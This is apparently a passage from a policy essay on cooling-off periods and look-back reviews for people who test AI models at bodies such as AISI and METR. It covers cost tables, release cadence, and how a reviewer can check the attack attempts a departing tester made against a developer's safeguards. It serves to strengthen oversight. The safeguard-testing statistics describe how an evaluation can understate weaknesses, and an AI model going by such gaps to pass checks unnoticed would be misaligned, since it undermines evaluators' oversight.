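A rule for AI testers should therefore not depend on salary or job title. If only lead testers had to wait, good people would decline to lead, which is the role where the testing body needs them most. A rule that depended on whose models she had tested in her last year would be harder to exploit. She could still avoid it by asking to stop testing B's models a year before she left, but then she would no longer be judging the company she hoped to join.

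### The case for a ban

The patent study supports a ban because it shows that people can favour future employers without anyone noticing at the time. They don't need to make a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. When the reward is a job, both sides only have to see how companies have treated lenient officials in the past, so there may be no message to find and nobody who could report the arrangement.

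A ban avoids this problem because nobody has to prove a motive. The only question is whether B hired the tester within the year, and her new job would probably be on her online profile within a week. Under section 207, by contrast, her help behind the scenes may be legal or illegal depending on what she intended.

A ban would also help honest testers. If one of them joins B soon after clearing its model, she cannot prove that she didn't clear it in exchange for the job. A year's gap would make that suspicion less plausible, though it would not remove it.

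Statistics are very unlikely to settle whether AI testers favor future employers. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need around 470 of one person's decisions about future employers, and as many about other companies, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the patent study. A tester might assess a dozen models in two years. If AI testers are as biased as patent examiners, nobody will be able to show it from their results for a long time, so waiting for proof is effectively a decision against a ban.

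### Who would still take the job

AI testers have few potential employers, which makes leniency tempting but also makes a ban on joining companies they have tested more restrictive. A bank examiner who can't work for one bank can apply to thousands of others, while someone at METR who had worked with all five developers in its pilot risk assessments would be barred from most of the companies that need her skills.

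A testing body could assign each tester to only two or three developers, so that a cooling-off rule would still let her take a job with the others. But she would then spend more time with the staff of the developers she tested, and the body would have fewer testers who could fill in when a colleague was ill or recused.

Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their findings as a case for cooling-off periods. Talented people may refuse to become examiners if they can't later take the jobs that suit them best. The prospect of those jobs may also make examiners work much harder, and the patent data can't show whether the extra effort outweighs the bias.

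The AI Office already struggles to recruit, and even METR can't offer shares as developers do. There is no good evidence on how many candidates would turn down a testing job because of a waiting period. People who accept AISI's pay have shown that money is not their main concern, so a short wait might put off fewer of them than the pay gap suggests. But it might put off the people AISI most needs, such as a researcher who plans to serve for a year and then return to building models.

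A ban that begins when a tester leaves also can't deal with loyalties she brought from earlier jobs. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a 2026 study of SEC staff who review company filings. It suggests that cooling-off rules of one or two years may underestimate how long professional loyalties last and how far they extend beyond a person's direct ties. One of the researchers told Blumberg, in *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, that the commission has to weigh this bias against the practical knowledge that people from industry bring. She thought a strict cutoff might be hard to apply with so few staff. A small testing body would find it even harder to apply one.

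### Waiting three, twelve or twenty-four months

How long a cooling-off period should last depends partly on how quickly the tester's knowledge goes out of date. Developers release models at irregular intervals. Between launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, Anthropic had three other launches, not counting a smaller model, for an average of about one every ten weeks. Some of these were modest updates, so the table also shows a slower pace of one major model every six months.

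It assumes that the tester earns AISI's usual maximum of £145,000, that AISI pays her in full while she waits, and that B would pay her £1 million a year.

| Waiting period | Cost to AISI | Pay she gives up | Releases at one every six months | Releases at Anthropic's 2025 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £36,250 | £213,750 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 12 months | £145,000 | £855,000 | 2 | About 5 |
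| 24 months | £290,000 | £1,710,000 | 4 | 10 or 11 |

A particular weakness in A's safeguards would often be gone within three months, especially if the testing body had reported it to A. Three months would be too short to protect A's research plans, which might cover the next year or two. After 12 months, most of what she knew about specific models would be of little use to B. A second year would be as burdensome as the first but would protect much less information.

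The skills B wants would also become outdated while she waited, because she would have no access to unreleased models and the field's methods change every few months. After two years, B might no longer want to hire her. That would make the ban a stronger deterrent against leniency, but it would also make taking the testing job much riskier.

AISI could afford the shorter periods. Suppose it has 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average, and ten of the 50 who leave each year go to developers. Three-month waits for all ten would cost £362,500 a year, or about 0.5% of its £66 million in funding. Twelve-month waits would cost £1.45 million and 24-month waits £2.9 million, or over 4% of its funding. CAISI's budget is only $10 million. If two people earning $197,200 left each year for developers, two-year waits would take up almost 8% of it.

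Full pay during the wait would cover less than 15% of what the tester could earn at B, but she accepted a similar gap when she joined AISI. A 12-month wait is therefore much like adding a third year to her two-year tour of duty, except that she would contribute nothing in that year. Unpaid waiting would be far worse for anyone without savings, and would leave testing to people who were already rich from shares in a developer.

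A sensible compromise would be three months on full pay for anyone who has recently seen a competitor's unreleased model, with a longer wait only for the few who know its research plans. A tester could serve some of the wait before she leaves. If she moves to work with no access to developers' secrets on 1 December and leaves on 28 February, her knowledge is three months old by then, and the testing body has had useful work from her in the meantime. British departments can already pay staff during a wait, while an evaluator in California could only offer the paid work, which she could refuse.

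The compromise would do more to protect secrets than to prevent leniency. A tester who would soften a report to get a job worth £1 million a year would probably still do so if they had to wait three months to start it.

### A look-back review for model tests

A look-back review deals with leniency more directly and doesn't restrict where she works, so even a California evaluator could require one. It should start when she tells her managers about B's offer. The Federal Reserve allows 60 days after an examiner leaves. For the tester, that would be 29 April, and by then B might already have released another model, relying on her report.

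The reviewer should be someone who did not supervise the work, and should first check how hard the tester tried to break B's safeguards. Suppose one of them fails against 1% of attacks, and each attempt is independent. If she stopped after 40 attempts, she had a 67% chance of seeing no failure and reporting that the safeguard had held. With 200 attempts, the number she made on A's model, the chance would have been 13%. Her report on B could therefore be accurate and still greatly favour B. The reviewer could see the difference in effort from the logs, if the testing body kept them.

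The reviewer could then run the missing 160 attempts. Nobody can repeat last year's examination of a loan book under the same conditions, but a developer can keep an old version of a model. The testing body's agreement with B would need to guarantee access to that version for, say, a year. The testing body could also ask another testing body for its results on the same model and use them as a benchmark, as the study of rating analysts did with other agencies' ratings.

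Drafts would be worth checking too. If a fault was "serious" in an early draft but "notable" in the published version, the reviewer should find out who changed the word and why. There may be a good reason, such as a fix that B made in the meantime.

If the review found a problem, the testing body would correct the report and say that the original tester had since joined B. Knowing this should make her more careful while she is still testing, without penalizing her if she does the work properly. But a reviewer can only repeat or extend what she tried. If she thought of an attack that would have beaten B's safeguards and never wrote it down, the reviewer could not tell from the logs.
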